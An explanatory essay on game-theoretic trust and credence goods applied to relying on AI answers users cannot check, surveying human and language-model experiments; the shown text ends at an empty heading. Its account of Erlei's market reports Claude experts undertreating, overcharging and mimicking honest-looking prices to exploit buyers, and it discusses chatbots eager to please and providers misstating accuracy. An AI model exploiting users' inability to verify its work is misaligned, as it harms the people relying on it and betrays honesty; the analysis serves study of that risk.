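# Relying on AI outputs that users cannot verify: trust games and what restores trust

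## The trust game and the answer that cannot be checked

People often ask AI systems questions they could not answer themselves, so they often cannot judge the answers either. Economists studied this situation long before chatbots, with doctors, car mechanics and used-car dealers as the better-informed party. The trust game is a simple model of it from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses. One player decides whether to rely on another, who then decides whether to honour or exploit that reliance.

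Suppose a tenant wants to move out nine months into a two-year lease. She pastes the lease into a chatbot and asks whether she can end it early without owing the remaining rent. The chatbot's answer is yes, under a clause on page four, if she gives sixty days' written notice. She knows no tenancy law and cannot afford a lawyer, and a wrong answer would have seemed just as plausible to her. She could discover a mistake only after giving notice and signing for another flat.

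### One round, move by move

The user moves first. She can rely on the provider (the company that builds or runs the chatbot) by acting on the answer, or she can ignore the answer and stay in the flat. If she stays, the game ends and both sides get nothing. If she relies on the provider, it can honour her reliance by paying for the computing time, legal sources and testing that a sound answer requires, or exploit it by giving her a quick, fluent answer that costs less to produce.

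| What happens | User's payoff | Provider's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The user does not rely | 0 | 0 |
| The user relies and the provider honours it | 4 | 2 |
| The user relies and the provider exploits it | -6 | 3 |

The figures are invented. The user's 4 is what she saves by leaving lawfully, and her -6 is the landlord's claim for unpaid rent, which she faces while already paying for the new flat. The provider earns 3 from a customer, or 2 if it does the work properly, because the work costs 1.

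Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, starting from the last move, which is the provider's. Once the user has relied, the provider gets 3 by exploiting her and 2 by not exploiting her, so it exploits her. The user can foresee this, so she compares -6 with 0 and stays in the flat. A single round therefore ends at 0, 0, although both players would have preferred 4, 2. A promise does not help, because the provider still faces the same choice between 2 and 3. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, trace this worry to Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that whoever performs first "has no assurance the other will perform".

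A chatbot's provider has done most of its work, or skipped it, before the tenant reads a word, whereas in the game the tenant moves first. This difference does not change the result as long as she cannot see what the provider chose. *The Trust Paradox* (James 2001) analyses a version in which both players choose at the same time. Exploiting still gives the provider a higher payoff if the tenant relies, and it avoids wasted effort if she does not, so she still stays away. If she could see the provider's choice before making her own, the provider would do the work, because she would rely only on sound work, and the provider prefers a payoff of 2 to 0.

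The name "trust game" comes from the economist David Kreps, who was writing about firms and their employees. According to Itoh's *A Retrospective* (2016), Kreps first presented the idea at a conference in Japan in July 1984, and the English version appeared in 1990 as a chapter on corporate culture. An employment contract cannot list every situation, so the employee has to trust the employer to settle the unlisted ones fairly. edegan.com's summary *Kreps (1990)* (2016) gives a version with milder payoffs for a buyer and a seller. Both get 0 if the buyer doesn't trust the seller, and both get 1 if the seller honours the buyer's trust. If the seller abuses it, the buyer loses 1 and the seller gains 2. Backward induction again predicts that the buyer won't trust the seller. Kreps's solution was reputation, which can form when the players expect to meet again. Experimenters have since turned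 the game into a cash exchange. In the version in EconPort's *Trust Game*, the first player either keeps 5 dollars or passes them on, and the experimenter triples the amount passed. People in the laboratory cooperate more than the theory predicts.

### How sure the user has to be

Backward induction leaves the user certain that the provider will exploit her, because it assumes that she knows the provider's payoffs and that the provider cares about nothing else. A real tenant is less certain than that. Let q be the chance, in her estimation, that the provider honours her reliance. Relying then brings her 4 with probability q and -6 with probability 1 - q, an average of

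4q - 6(1 - q) = 10q - 6.

Her expected gain is positive when q exceeds 0.6. At q = 0.5 she loses 1 on average, and at q = 0.8 she gains 2. *On the Reliability of Trusting* (James, 2001) sets out the sociologist James Coleman's version of the rule, under which she should rely on the answer when q/(1 - q) is larger than the possible loss divided by the possible gain. Here the loss divided by the gain is 6/4, or 1.5, so q must again exceed 0.6.

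The threshold depends on what the user stands to lose and gain. For a loss L and a gain G, it is L/(L + G). If the tenant asks the same chatbot for a restaurant, she might lose 1 from a bad answer and gain 4 from a good one, so she needs q above only 0.2. If she asks about the dose of a medicine, with the same gain but a loss of 36, she needs q above 0.9. If the chatbot gives good answers eight times in ten, she would be right to use it for the restaurant but not for the medicine. Claims that people trust AI "too much" or "too little" are therefore hard to assess without knowing what they use it for. The payoffs can also include feelings. If finding out that she was misled would hurt the tenant by a further 4, her loss on her original question rises to 10 and her threshold to about 0.71.

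A weakness of the rule, as James points out, is that it does not explain where the user gets q. In his own model, the people she might rely on differ in how much they dislike breaking an agreement. She knows how this dislike is distributed across the group but not how strong it is in the person she deals with, and q is the share of people whose dislike outweighs the gain from shirking. In the tenant's game that gain is 1, so she should rely if she thinks more than six in ten providers would give up 1 to keep faith with her. The 0, 0 outcome is the special case in which no provider would. A large pool of providers fits the AI market poorly, since a few companies run most of the chatbots that people use. For the tenant, q is closer to a judgement about one company and one kind of question.

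Whether users lose anything by holding back depends on what the provider would have done. If the provider would have honoured the tenant's reliance, her caution leaves them with 0, 0 instead of 4, 2. If the provider would have exploited it, 4, 2 was never available, and her caution spares her a loss of 6 while the provider misses a gain of 3. James considers both mistakes, trusting someone who does not deserve it and failing to trust someone who does. We cannot distinguish these mistakes by measuring only how much people rely on AI.

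Holding back is also a real loss to both sides when the provider would have exploited the user if left free, but could have committed itself not to. Suppose a contract makes the provider pay a penalty whenever it exploits her. In *The Trust Paradox*, James gives two conditions for this to work. The penalty must exceed what the provider gains by exploiting, and the cost of observing and proving what it did must stay below what the user gains when her reliance is honoured. In the tenant's game, that means a penalty above 1 and a cost of proof below 4. The provider should welcome the contract, since it earns 2 with it and 0 without it, and it would pay up to 2 for a credible way to commit itself.

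A penalty requires proof that the provider cut corners, and a court cannot get that proof from an answer nobody can check. Klein and Leffler note that even where proof is possible, warranties and lawsuits are expensive, and the threat of losing repeat customers may be a cheaper guarantee.

James also sees a paradox here. If the penalty is large enough, the user has nothing left to fear, and it is doubtful whether "trust" is still the right word. The word hardly matters for the tenant, who only has to decide whether to hand in her notice. This is a good reason to talk about reliance, meaning the act, and to keep it separate from her feelings about the system.

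### Before, later or never

"Cannot check" covers several situations, which differ in when, if ever, the user learns whether the answer was correct. The tenant's question can lead to any of them.

With more money, she could have paid a lawyer to check the answer before acting on it, and she would have had to decide whether the check was worth the fee. A fee above 4 would exceed the most she could gain from a good answer. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, expect checking to cost more with AI than with people or shops, because the user sees less of how the system works and the system is less able to explain what it did.

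Without a lawyer, she learns whether the answer was right when the landlord accepts her notice or sues. That is too late for this decision, but it can inform her next one. Most everyday advice from chatbots is probably similar, in that users discover a mistake after acting on it, such as when a recipe fails or they find that the train does not run on Sundays.

Now suppose the chatbot had wrongly answered no. The tenant stays and pays rent for the remaining fifteen months. She loses the 4 she would have saved, and she never finds out because nobody tells her that she could have left. If she later looks back on how well the chatbot has served her, she will count only the errors she discovered, such as the wrong yes, so a system whose mistakes lean towards caution will look better to her than it is.

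Economists classify goods in a similar way. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, describe search goods such as clothes, which a buyer can inspect before paying, and experience goods such as wine, whose quality she discovers by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality remains uncertain even after use, with repairs as their typical example. A driver can tell that her repaired car runs again, but not whether it needed the new engine she paid for or just a turn of a screw. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, explain that the customer can judge afterwards whether the service was sufficient, but not whether it was necessary.

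The buyer of a credence good depends on the seller both to find out what she needs and to supply it, which is a narrower case than a good whose quality is never revealed. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three ways this can go wrong. The seller may provide less than the customer needs (undertreatment), provide more than she needs (overtreatment), or do a small job and bill for a large one (overcharging). AI services can have the same structure. A customer who pays by the amount of computing asks a coding assistant to stop a program from crashing, and it rewrites a whole module when changing one line would have been enough. The program now runs, but unless she reads code, she can't tell that she paid for more work than she needed.

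Some evidence suggests that sellers use this advantage. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to undergo one of seven major operations. Doctors may be healthier than their patients or more afraid of surgery, so unnecessary treatment may not explain the whole gap. Still, we would expect a gap in this direction if patients who can judge a recommendation receive fewer bad ones.

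Whether and when a mistake is discovered limits what can restore reliance. Later discovery can damage the provider's reputation, but the provider loses nothing if the mistake never comes to light, however often the user returns.

### Cutting corners and lacking ability

So far the provider could give a good answer and only had to decide whether to make the effort. Suppose instead that it did everything it could, but the chatbot still got the lease wrong because its training included very little tenancy law. The tenant loses 6 in either case and cannot tell which one occurred, but preventing the loss is a different problem in each.

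Economists use the term moral hazard for problems caused by hidden action, where the other party makes a choice the user cannot see, such as sending the tenant's question to a cheaper model. They use adverse selection for problems caused by hidden quality, a fixed property the user cannot see before she chooses. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention both in a footnote on experts: one expert may privately know that he is not very good at diagnosis, and another may be good at it but make little effort. Which term applies depends partly on timing. The provider chose a year ago how much law to put into the training data, but for the tenant tonight that is a fixed property of the chatbot.

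*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the classic account of hidden quality. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) ranked this article about used cars as probably the most important single contribution to its field. In Akerlof's example, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners know the quality of their own car and value it at that amount. Buyers value any car at one and a half times its quality but cannot tell one from another. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has quality 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. At a lower price, owners of the better remaining cars also refuse to sell, and the average falls again. At any price p, the average car on offer is worth only three quarters of p to a buyer, so no cars sell, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its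 owner.

A penalty for laziness would not change anyone's choices here, because the owner of a bad car did not make it bad. It might help if owners of good cars could show that their cars are good, or carry the risk themselves. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licences among the institutions that do this.

His result also depends on the seller knowing more than the buyer. When both have the same uncertain estimate of each car's quality, the cars sell. Similarly, an AI provider may not know how well its system handles the tenancy law of a particular country. If the provider knows as little as the tenant, she may still get a bad answer, but the market need not collapse in the way Akerlof describes.

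The tenant's decision depends on the overall chance of a good answer, which combines the two sources of failure. Suppose that corner-cutting always produces a bad answer, that the provider does honest work with probability 0.8, and that honest work yields a good answer with probability 0.7. The chance of a good answer is then 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, just under the threshold, so she should stay in the flat. A penalty that made the provider work honestly every time would raise the chance to 0.7, and relying on the answer would gain her 1 on average. But if honest work succeeded only half the time, no penalty on corner-cutting could raise the chance above 0.5. She would need a better system or a way to tell which of its answers are good.

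Bad incentives do not always show up as hidden actions, or lack of ability as hidden quality. Han and colleagues give the example of a virtual sales agent on a shop's website, which may recommend more expensive products or those of manufacturers with which the seller has a special relationship. If the shop had the agent built that way, the bias is a fixed property of the software by the time a customer uses it, even though it came from the shop's incentives. More training data would not remove the bias, because the shop intended it.

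The example also doesn't specify whether the second player is the model that produces the answer or the provider that built it and collects the money. Han and colleagues treat the agent as a player that acts for its designer's goals, which is one of several possible readings.

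## People playing the trust game with a machine

Experimenters first ran the trust game with two human players. Many later studies copy the investment game, a version that Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995). Two strangers in separate rooms get 10 dollars each. The sender decides how much of her 10 to pass to the receiver, the experimenters triple that amount, and the receiver decides how much of the tripled sum to give back. They play once, and not even the experimenters can link a decision to a person, so the receiver doesn't have to worry about reputation or punishment. A receiver who cares only about money keeps everything. By backward induction, a sender who expects this passes nothing, and both go home with 10 dollars. If she passed all her money, they would have 40 dollars between them instead of 20.

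Almost no sender followed this logic. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a summary of the experiment, reports that 30 of the 32 senders passed some money. The average across all senders was $5.16, and five passed all $10. Of the 28 receivers whose sender passed more than a dollar, 12 gave back a dollar or nothing, and another 12 gave back more than the sender had passed. On average, senders got back 50 cents less than they passed, so the average sender finished with $9.50 and the average receiver with almost $21.

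Ashraf et al. (2006) point out in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* that senders also lost money on average in many later experiments. People still typically send about half of what they have, according to *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025), which cites a 2011 paper by Johnson and Mislin. The prediction that senders will send nothing is therefore a poor description of their behavior, although a sender who sent nothing would have ended up with slightly more money than the average sender.

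Berg and colleagues also gave 28 new pairs a report on what the first 32 had done. Senders passed $5.36, about the same as before, but now got back $6.46, a profit of $1.10. The rise in repayments was significant only at the 10% level, so it may have been due to chance. If it was real, the report affected the receivers more than the senders, perhaps because it showed them that repaying was normal.

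### The odds people ask of a person and of chance

If first movers in a trust game saw trust purely as an investment, they would care about the chance of a good outcome and not about who or what produces it. *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) tested this with 145 students in the Boston area. Each first mover chose between a sure 10 dollars and a gamble that paid either 15 or 8. In one version, another participant decided the outcome by choosing either 15 dollars for each of them or 22 for herself and 8 for the first mover. In the second, a draw from a bowl of marbles decided it, and another participant received the same 15 or 22 dollars without making a choice. The third version used the marbles but had no other participant.

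Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked the first movers how high the chance of getting 15 dollars had to be for them to take the gamble. They played if the true chance, which they did not know, was at least that high, and otherwise got the 10 dollars. Nobody could gain by exaggerating, because their answer did not change the true chance, only whether they played.

| What decides the outcome | First movers | Mean chance demanded | Median |
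|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 31 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Marbles, with a second person also receiving money | 29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Marbles, with nobody else involved | 25 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

The gamble risks 2 dollars to gain 5, so the threshold L/(L + G) is 2/7, or about 0.29. People demanded a slightly higher probability than that when marbles decided the outcome and a far higher one when a person did. We would expect a demand of 0.54 from somebody who counted the 2-dollar loss as almost 6. Bohnet and Zeckhauser call the additional loss a betrayal cost, and it raises the threshold as hurt feelings raised the tenant's from 0.6 to 0.71. The caution cost the first movers very little, because only 9 of the 31 second players honoured trust, and at that rate the gamble was worth about 10 dollars, the same as the sure payment.

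Besides fearing betrayal, people may dislike giving up control, having to judge a stranger's character, or depending on somebody's kindness for money, and any of these could help explain the gap. Bohnet and Zeckhauser concede that their data cannot separate these explanations. They favour betrayal because employers in other experiments paid to punish workers who had let them down, which a mere dislike of losing control would not explain. The gap doesn't seem limited to Boston students. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues found that people in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States generally demanded better odds from a person than from chance.

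If betrayal is what people mind, they should require better odds of a good outcome to trust a person than to rely on a machine that has no intentions towards them.

### When the partner is a language model

In the largest of these experiments, people relied on the machine less than on a human. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five two-player games for money, including a trust game in which the first player chooses whether to rely on the second. One player in every pair was supported by ChatGPT, which sometimes decided for that player. When participants knew that ChatGPT would decide for the other player, 62% relied on it, compared with 74% when a human would decide. As second players, they gave back an average of 2.35 when ChatGPT had decided to trust them and 2.55 when a human had.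 The preprint of the same experiment, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), reports a loss of 6% of the players' expected payoff over all five games.

The result from Dvorak and colleagues does not refute betrayal aversion. Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked what chance of a good outcome people would demand before trusting, whereas Dvorak and colleagues observed whether people relied on the other player, which also depends on how likely they thought a good outcome was. Participants rated the AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than humans, at 2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4. Even if they demanded a lower chance of a good outcome from the AI, they could have avoided relying on it because they thought that outcome was less likely. A person could also still betray them, because ChatGPT played on behalf of a human who kept the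 winnings and who, in some treatments, had chosen to hand over the decision.

Participants behaved differently when they knew they were facing an AI, but when they could not tell whether a human or ChatGPT had decided, they behaved about the same as with a known human. An index of how far their choices in the five games raised payoffs was 0.65 with a known AI, 0.69 with a known human and 0.71 when they could not tell. Yet they expected other players to use ChatGPT, and 41% of those who could secretly hand over their decision did so. If they had been weighing the chance of facing a machine, we would expect an index between 0.65 and 0.69, so they seem to have reacted to the label itself.

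On these numbers, hiding the label left the players better off. But the label did not show participants how often ChatGPT proves reliable, which a user like the tenant needs to know. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of disclosing a system's success rate. It is also old for this technology, since the preprint appeared in January 2024, when ChatGPT had been public for little more than a year. But prior experience with ChatGPT did not significantly reduce the loss, which is some reason to doubt that familiarity alone has removed the effect since then.

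Earlier experiments with simpler algorithms had similar results. According to a summary by Dvorak and colleagues, people often act more rationally, more selfishly and less emotionally towards an algorithm than towards a person. But this may depend on the country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 600 people in Japan and 604 in the United States played a single round of either the trust game or the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted not to. Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, while Japanese participants cooperated equally with both.

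*Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* attributes lower trust in AI agents to their perceived lack of warmth. In the study, 400 US residents played a trust game for real money, and the second player varied in whether it was an AI agent or a human and in how warm and competent it appeared. But a warmer manner did not reliably raise trust in a larger experiment. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat with versions of GPT-4o that differed in how human they seemed. The most humanlike version wrote informally, varied its response speed, had a name and showed empathy. Participants then played a trust game for money with the chatbot as second player, knowing that it would try to maximise its own points. They rated the humanlike version as more human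 but not more competent. Trust did not generally rise, and the effects differed between countries. This is reassuring if we worry that friendly design leads people to rely on bad answers, although a brief chat about harmless topics is quite different from months of daily use.

Whether people were right to hold back depends on how much the models would have returned. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard gave back between 23% and 32% of what they received, while humans gave back 17%. If those percentages are shares of a tripled sum, as in the investment game, a sender needs a third of it back to break even, so she would have lost a little even with the most generous model and more with a human. These are old models, and a model cannot spend the points it keeps. The chatbot in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' game had a stake only because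 the experimenters assigned it one.

### The objection that a machine cannot betray

Some philosophers conclude that nobody trusts a machine at all. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, reviews the dispute, which goes back to Annette Baier's 1986 distinction between reliance and trust. Relying on a tide to come in or a microwave door to open only means acting on the assumption that it will. Trust also involves the other party's attitude towards us. Baier called it "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Ryan (2020) and Hatherley (2020) argue that an AI system has no mental states or moral obligations and so can bear us neither good will nor ill will, which means we can rely on it but cannot trust it.

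Not everybody accepts Baier's account, even for trust between people. Ferrario mentions the philosopher Richard Holton's example of a confidence trickster, who relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. The objection still matters in practice, because penalties and the loss of customers can deter exploitation only if somebody stands to gain from letting the user down.

Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for her sore back. The chatbot wrongly says yes, though the combination can cause serious bleeding. Its provider charges a flat subscription and sells neither drug, and the right answer would have used the same computing time. As in the earlier example about a dose of medicine, a right answer is worth 4 to her and a wrong one −36, so relying on the answer benefits her on average only if q is above 0.9. The provider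 gets 2 whether the answer is right or wrong.

The provider receives 2 in both cells and so has no reason to prefer either outcome, which means backward induction makes no prediction. Bohnet and Zeckhauser report a measure of the second player's temptation from earlier work by Snijders and Keren. The measure is the second player's gain from exploiting trust, divided by the difference between the two players' payoffs when that happens. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game scores 0.5 and the tenant's game 1/9, but the patient's game scores 0. The patient's position is much closer to that of the students who bet on marbles while somebody else also received money.

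### Three replies and a contract

The trust game can still apply if the second player is the provider, which does have a stake. It gained nothing from giving the patient a wrong answer, but months earlier it had to decide how carefully to test the chatbot on drug interactions. Suppose testing costs 1 per customer and raises the share of right answers from 85% to 95%. The patient's average result, 40q - 36, is then 2 with testing and -2 without it, while the provider earns 2 if it tests and 3 if it doesn't. This is the tenant's problem again, at an earlier move, and the patient should not rely on the chatbot unless something penalizes the provider for errors.

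I find this reply convincing about the testing but not about the individual answer. Even the careful provider's chatbot is wrong five times in a hundred. A wrong answer is three times as likely from the provider that skipped the testing, so it gives her some reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that anybody exploited her. The trust game explains why a provider might under-invest in testing, but not why the chatbot got this question wrong, which depends on its training and the limits of the technology.

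*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) treats the model as the second player. The person delegates a task, such as a literature review or investment advice, and the model determines how far the result justifies her trust. The comparison is imperfect because a receiver in the investment game keeps whatever he does not return, but when a model invents a reference, nobody keeps what the person loses.

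A defender of this view could answer that training gives models dispositions that work like preferences, even if they have nothing to spend. Some evidence for this comes from models in the sender's role. *Social Priors* (2026) compared language models after prosocial and after antisocial training in an investment game with 10 dollars. The open model OLMo sent a stranger $2.30 before either kind of training, $3.40 after prosocial training and $1.10 after antisocial training. Different expectations do not explain the gap, because OLMo forecast a slightly lower return from sending all 10 dollars after prosocial training ($12.60) than after antisocial training ($13.20). The training therefore changed something other than the forecast, which is consistent with a change in preferences. These preferences would be odd, though, because both versions forecast a profit from sending everything but sent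 very little. *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* also cautions that such games capture only a narrow part of decisions about trust.

We could test for such a disposition in the patient's case. Suppose she had said she hoped to take ibuprofen because nothing else helps. If the chatbot correctly says no once we delete that remark, its training has probably made it too eager to please, which resembles a motive. If it says yes both times, it more likely lacks the knowledge. The provider can use this distinction to decide what to fix. The distinction matters less to the patient, for whom an eager-to-please model is a case of hidden quality. Any penalty would therefore have to work through the provider, which can retrain the model.

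Ferrario avoids the question of motives. He treats trust as a property of reliance that comes in degrees, so a user trusts a system more when she relies on it with less checking or more confidence. Of two patients who rely on a chatbot, the one who simply takes the pill trusts it more than the one who phones a pharmacist after every answer. This account applies even when nobody could betray the patient, and it makes the observable prediction that she will phone the pharmacist more often after a bad experience. A formal model of repeated checking, discussed in a later section, builds on the same idea.

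Ferrario's account fits poorly when users cannot check an output. If the pharmacy is closed and the patient is in pain, she may take the pill despite serious doubts, and her failure to check then shows only that she had no alternative. Ferrario can point to her lack of confidence, but confidence is much harder to observe than phone calls made to check. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, by Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, distinguishes trust from reliance. It follows Mayer and colleagues' 1995 definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable whether or not one can monitor the other party, and it treats reliance as behaviour that may also come from time pressure or social conformity. This distinction fits the patient better, and it means that the 62% who relied on ChatGPT in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues did not necessarily trust it, in this sense, more than the other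 38% did.

None of these replies settles whether she was right to take the pill. The idea of contractual trust, which Jacovi and colleagues proposed in 2021, helps here. As Irlenbusch (2026) explains it in *Human Trust in AI*, trust is warranted when the system's actual trustworthiness causes it. The contract can be a public claim about what the system does. Suppose the provider has stated that its chatbot is right about 95 in 100 drug combinations, the figure is true, and the patient relied on the chatbot because of it. Her reliance was then warranted, since 0.95 is above her threshold of 0.9, and she was unlucky. If she relied on it because the answer was fluent and polite, her reliance was unwarranted even though the chatbot was just as accurate, because she would have relied on a less accurate one too.

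This standard applies without ill will from the machine or profit from the error, but it requires somebody to measure the 95 and report it honestly, which the patient cannot do herself. If the true figure were 85 and the provider knew it, the provider would be a second player after all, having misled her before she typed her question.

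## Language models selling advice in an experimental market

In the investment game, a sender who distrusts the receiver can only keep her money. People who buy advice can also compare sellers and prices, and sometimes a rule limits what the seller can do to them. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) tested how well competition and rules protect buyers when language models do the selling, the buying or both. He used a market for credence goods, in which the buyer doesn't know which service she needs. The design comes from Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), an experiment with 936 students.

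### Four buyers, four experts and three rules

Suppose the sellers, whom Erlei calls experts, are tax advisers. Each market has four experts and four buyers. A buyer knows that her tax return is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, but not which it has. A full review solves either problem and costs the expert 6. A quick correction costs him 2 and solves only a small problem. The buyer pays the expert whether or not he solves her problem, and gains 10 only if he does. If she stays out of the market, she gets 1.6. Erlei's participants read neutral instructions about a "Player A" and a "Player B", with no mention of taxes.

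Each expert first posts two prices, one for each service, in whole numbers from 1 to 11. The buyers see all the prices, and each picks an expert or stays out. The expert then learns, for free and without error, which problem the buyer has. He chooses a service and charges either of his two prices. Since he always knows how to help her, a bad result can only come from his choices.

Erlei compared three sets of rules:

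- With no rules, the expert can undertreat (do only a quick correction on a big problem), overtreat or overcharge.
- Under verifiability, the buyer can see which service she received, so the expert can bill only for that one. This prevents overcharging.
- Under liability, the expert has to solve the problem. This prevents undertreatment, but he can still overtreat or overcharge.

Verifiability has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. A client can confirm, as with an itemised bill, that the expert did a full review of a tax return, but not that the return needed one. Liability is stricter here than in law, because the game prevents the expert from leaving a problem unsolved instead of relying on lawsuits or damages.

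### Where the 12 and the 24 come from

If every buyer gets the service she needs, each gains 10 and the service costs 4 on average, which leaves 6 per buyer and 24 for the market. The quick correction solves only half of the problems, so if every buyer gets it, the average gain is 5 and the cost is 2, which leaves 3 per buyer and 12 for the market. If nobody trades, the four buyers have 1.6 each, or 6.4 together. Prices only determine how buyers and experts divide these totals.

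Backward induction predicts which total the market reaches if all the experts care only about money. With no rules, an expert does the quick correction and charges his higher price, P. The buyer gains 10 half of the time and always pays P, so she expects

0.5 × 10 - P = 5 - P.

This beats the 1.6 from staying out only if P is below 3.4, so the highest whole-number price that meets this condition is 3. Competition pushes the price down to 3, where each buyer earns 2 and each expert earns 1. The market's total income is 4 × (2 + 1) = 12.

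Under verifiability, an expert earns the margin on the service he performs. At prices of 3 and 7, he earns 1 on either service, so he gains nothing by choosing the wrong one, and the theory assumes that he chooses the right one. The buyer pays 5 on average and keeps 5, so the market's income is 4 × (5 + 1) = 24. At prices of 4 and 7, the expert would earn 2 on the quick correction and 1 on the full review, so the buyer should expect the quick correction whatever her problem is. A careful buyer can therefore predict an expert's conduct from the gap between his prices. He gains nothing by cheating her if the gap is 4, the difference in costs.

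Under liability, the expert solves every problem at an average cost of 4 and always charges the higher price. Competition brings that price down to 5, so the expert earns 1 and the buyer keeps 5. The total is again 24, because overcharging only moves money from buyers to experts.

The two rules are equally good in theory, but verifiability also assumes that buyers understand margins and that experts are honest when honesty costs them nothing.

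### AI agents trading with each other

Erlei first gave both the expert and buyer roles to the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was almost a year old when the study appeared. The prompts told one group of experts to maximise their own payoff, a second to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, and a third to maximise the total payoff of both. A fourth group got no objective. Buyers could not see these instructions. Erlei ran 40 markets for each combination of rule and objective.

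Without liability, no AI buyer bought anything in any of the 320 markets. Price was part of the reason. With no rules, the experts' higher price was between 5 and 8, so a buyer who expected the worst would expect to earn nothing or lose money. Experts maximising their own payoff did nearly always plan to undertreat and overcharge, and those without an objective often planned to cheat too.

But experts who cared about fairness or the total payoff mostly planned to treat buyers honestly. The total-payoff experts charged 4 and 8, so a buyer treated honestly would have earned 4 on average, 2.4 more than by staying out. She could not tell whether staying out protected her or lost her money. Verifiability did not help, even though the total-payoff experts again charged 4 and 8, a price gap that should reassure a careful buyer.

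Under liability every AI buyer bought, and the market reached its maximum of 24 under all four objectives. The experts' higher price was 7 or 8 instead of the predicted 5. The objective determined who gained:

| Objective in the expert's prompt | Buyers' income | Experts' income |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| Maximise own payoff | 12 | 12 |
| Fairness | 15.68 | 8.32 |
| Maximise total payoff | 8.64 | 15.36 |

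The experts in the last row overcharged 92% of the time. Overcharging doesn't change the total, so an expert who cares only about the total has no reason to avoid it. The same objective made the model honest when there were no rules, but under liability it left buyers worse off than self-interest did.

These forty markets provide less evidence than forty groups of people would, because copies of one model with one prompt behave almost identically. Erlei reports a single price pair for each combination of rule and objective. He also tried Claude Opus, GPT-4o and several Llama models, but they had trouble following the game. The prompt without an objective was not neutral, since it included instructions to find a strategy and plan ahead.

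### People on one side or both

Erlei then ran the market with about 300 people in each role, recruited online in the United States and playing for money. With no rules, 66% of buyers bought from an expert. Verifiability left that share unchanged, and liability raised it to 78%.

When there were no rules, buying was reasonable for many buyers. The most common prices were 4 and 8. At these prices, a buyer gets 4 on average from an honest expert and -3 from a selfish one, against 1.6 for staying out. She risks losing 4.6 (L) to gain 2.4 (G), so by the rule L/(L + G) she should buy if at least 66% of experts are honest. About 70% of the experts planned to be honest with all four of their possible buyers, which is slightly above that threshold.

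Next, Claude replaced the human experts. It was prompted to maximise the payoff of a person who would receive its earnings, and the buyers knew that they were dealing with an AI that played for somebody else. With no rules, the share who bought fell to 44%. Under liability, it was 78%, the same as with human experts. The table shows efficiency, the market's income as a share of its highest possible income. For the AI agents without liability, efficiency is 6.4, the income from staying out, divided by 24.

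| Buyers and experts | No rules | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI buyers, AI experts | 27% | 27% | 100% |
| Human buyers, human experts | 61% | 65% | 84% |
| Human buyers, AI experts | 37% | 39% | 84% |

Liability was the only rule that made a large difference in all three pairings, and human sellers were the only ones who did fairly well without it. An experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter had a similar result. In its markets without competition, liability raised efficiency from below 20% to above 80%, while verifiability had no significant effect.

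The 44% who bought from Claude with no rules would have done better to stay out. Claude set prices of 3 and 5 but always did the quick correction and billed 5, so a buyer earned nothing on average. The four buyers in a market earned 3.58 together, compared with 6.4 if they had all stayed out. Buyers were therefore right to be more cautious towards the AI.

Erlei also tested a version of Claude with 300 past decisions by human buyers in its prompt, including the prices those buyers had seen. Under verifiability, this version charged 4 and 8, as many human experts do, and its share of buyers rose to 67%, about the same as for human experts. It then did the quick correction for every buyer. It would have earned 2 on either service, so it gained nothing by leaving the big problems unsolved, but its buyers earned 1 on average instead of 4. Equal margins are a useful sign of honesty among people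 who prefer not to cheat when they gain nothing from it, but Claude reproduced the prices without that preference.

Under liability, Claude and the human experts created the same share of the possible income but divided it differently. Human buyers kept 66% of the income with human experts and 38% with Claude, which charged them 8. With no rules, the shares were 70% and 41%. These shares are safer to compare than the published totals, because the totals for the human markets imply an average of about three buyers per group instead of four. All the results with human buyers and AI experts come from a model instructed to maximise its own side's payoff, so they show what a seller could do with such a model but not how it would treat people without that instruction.

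### Telling buyers what the AI is trying to do

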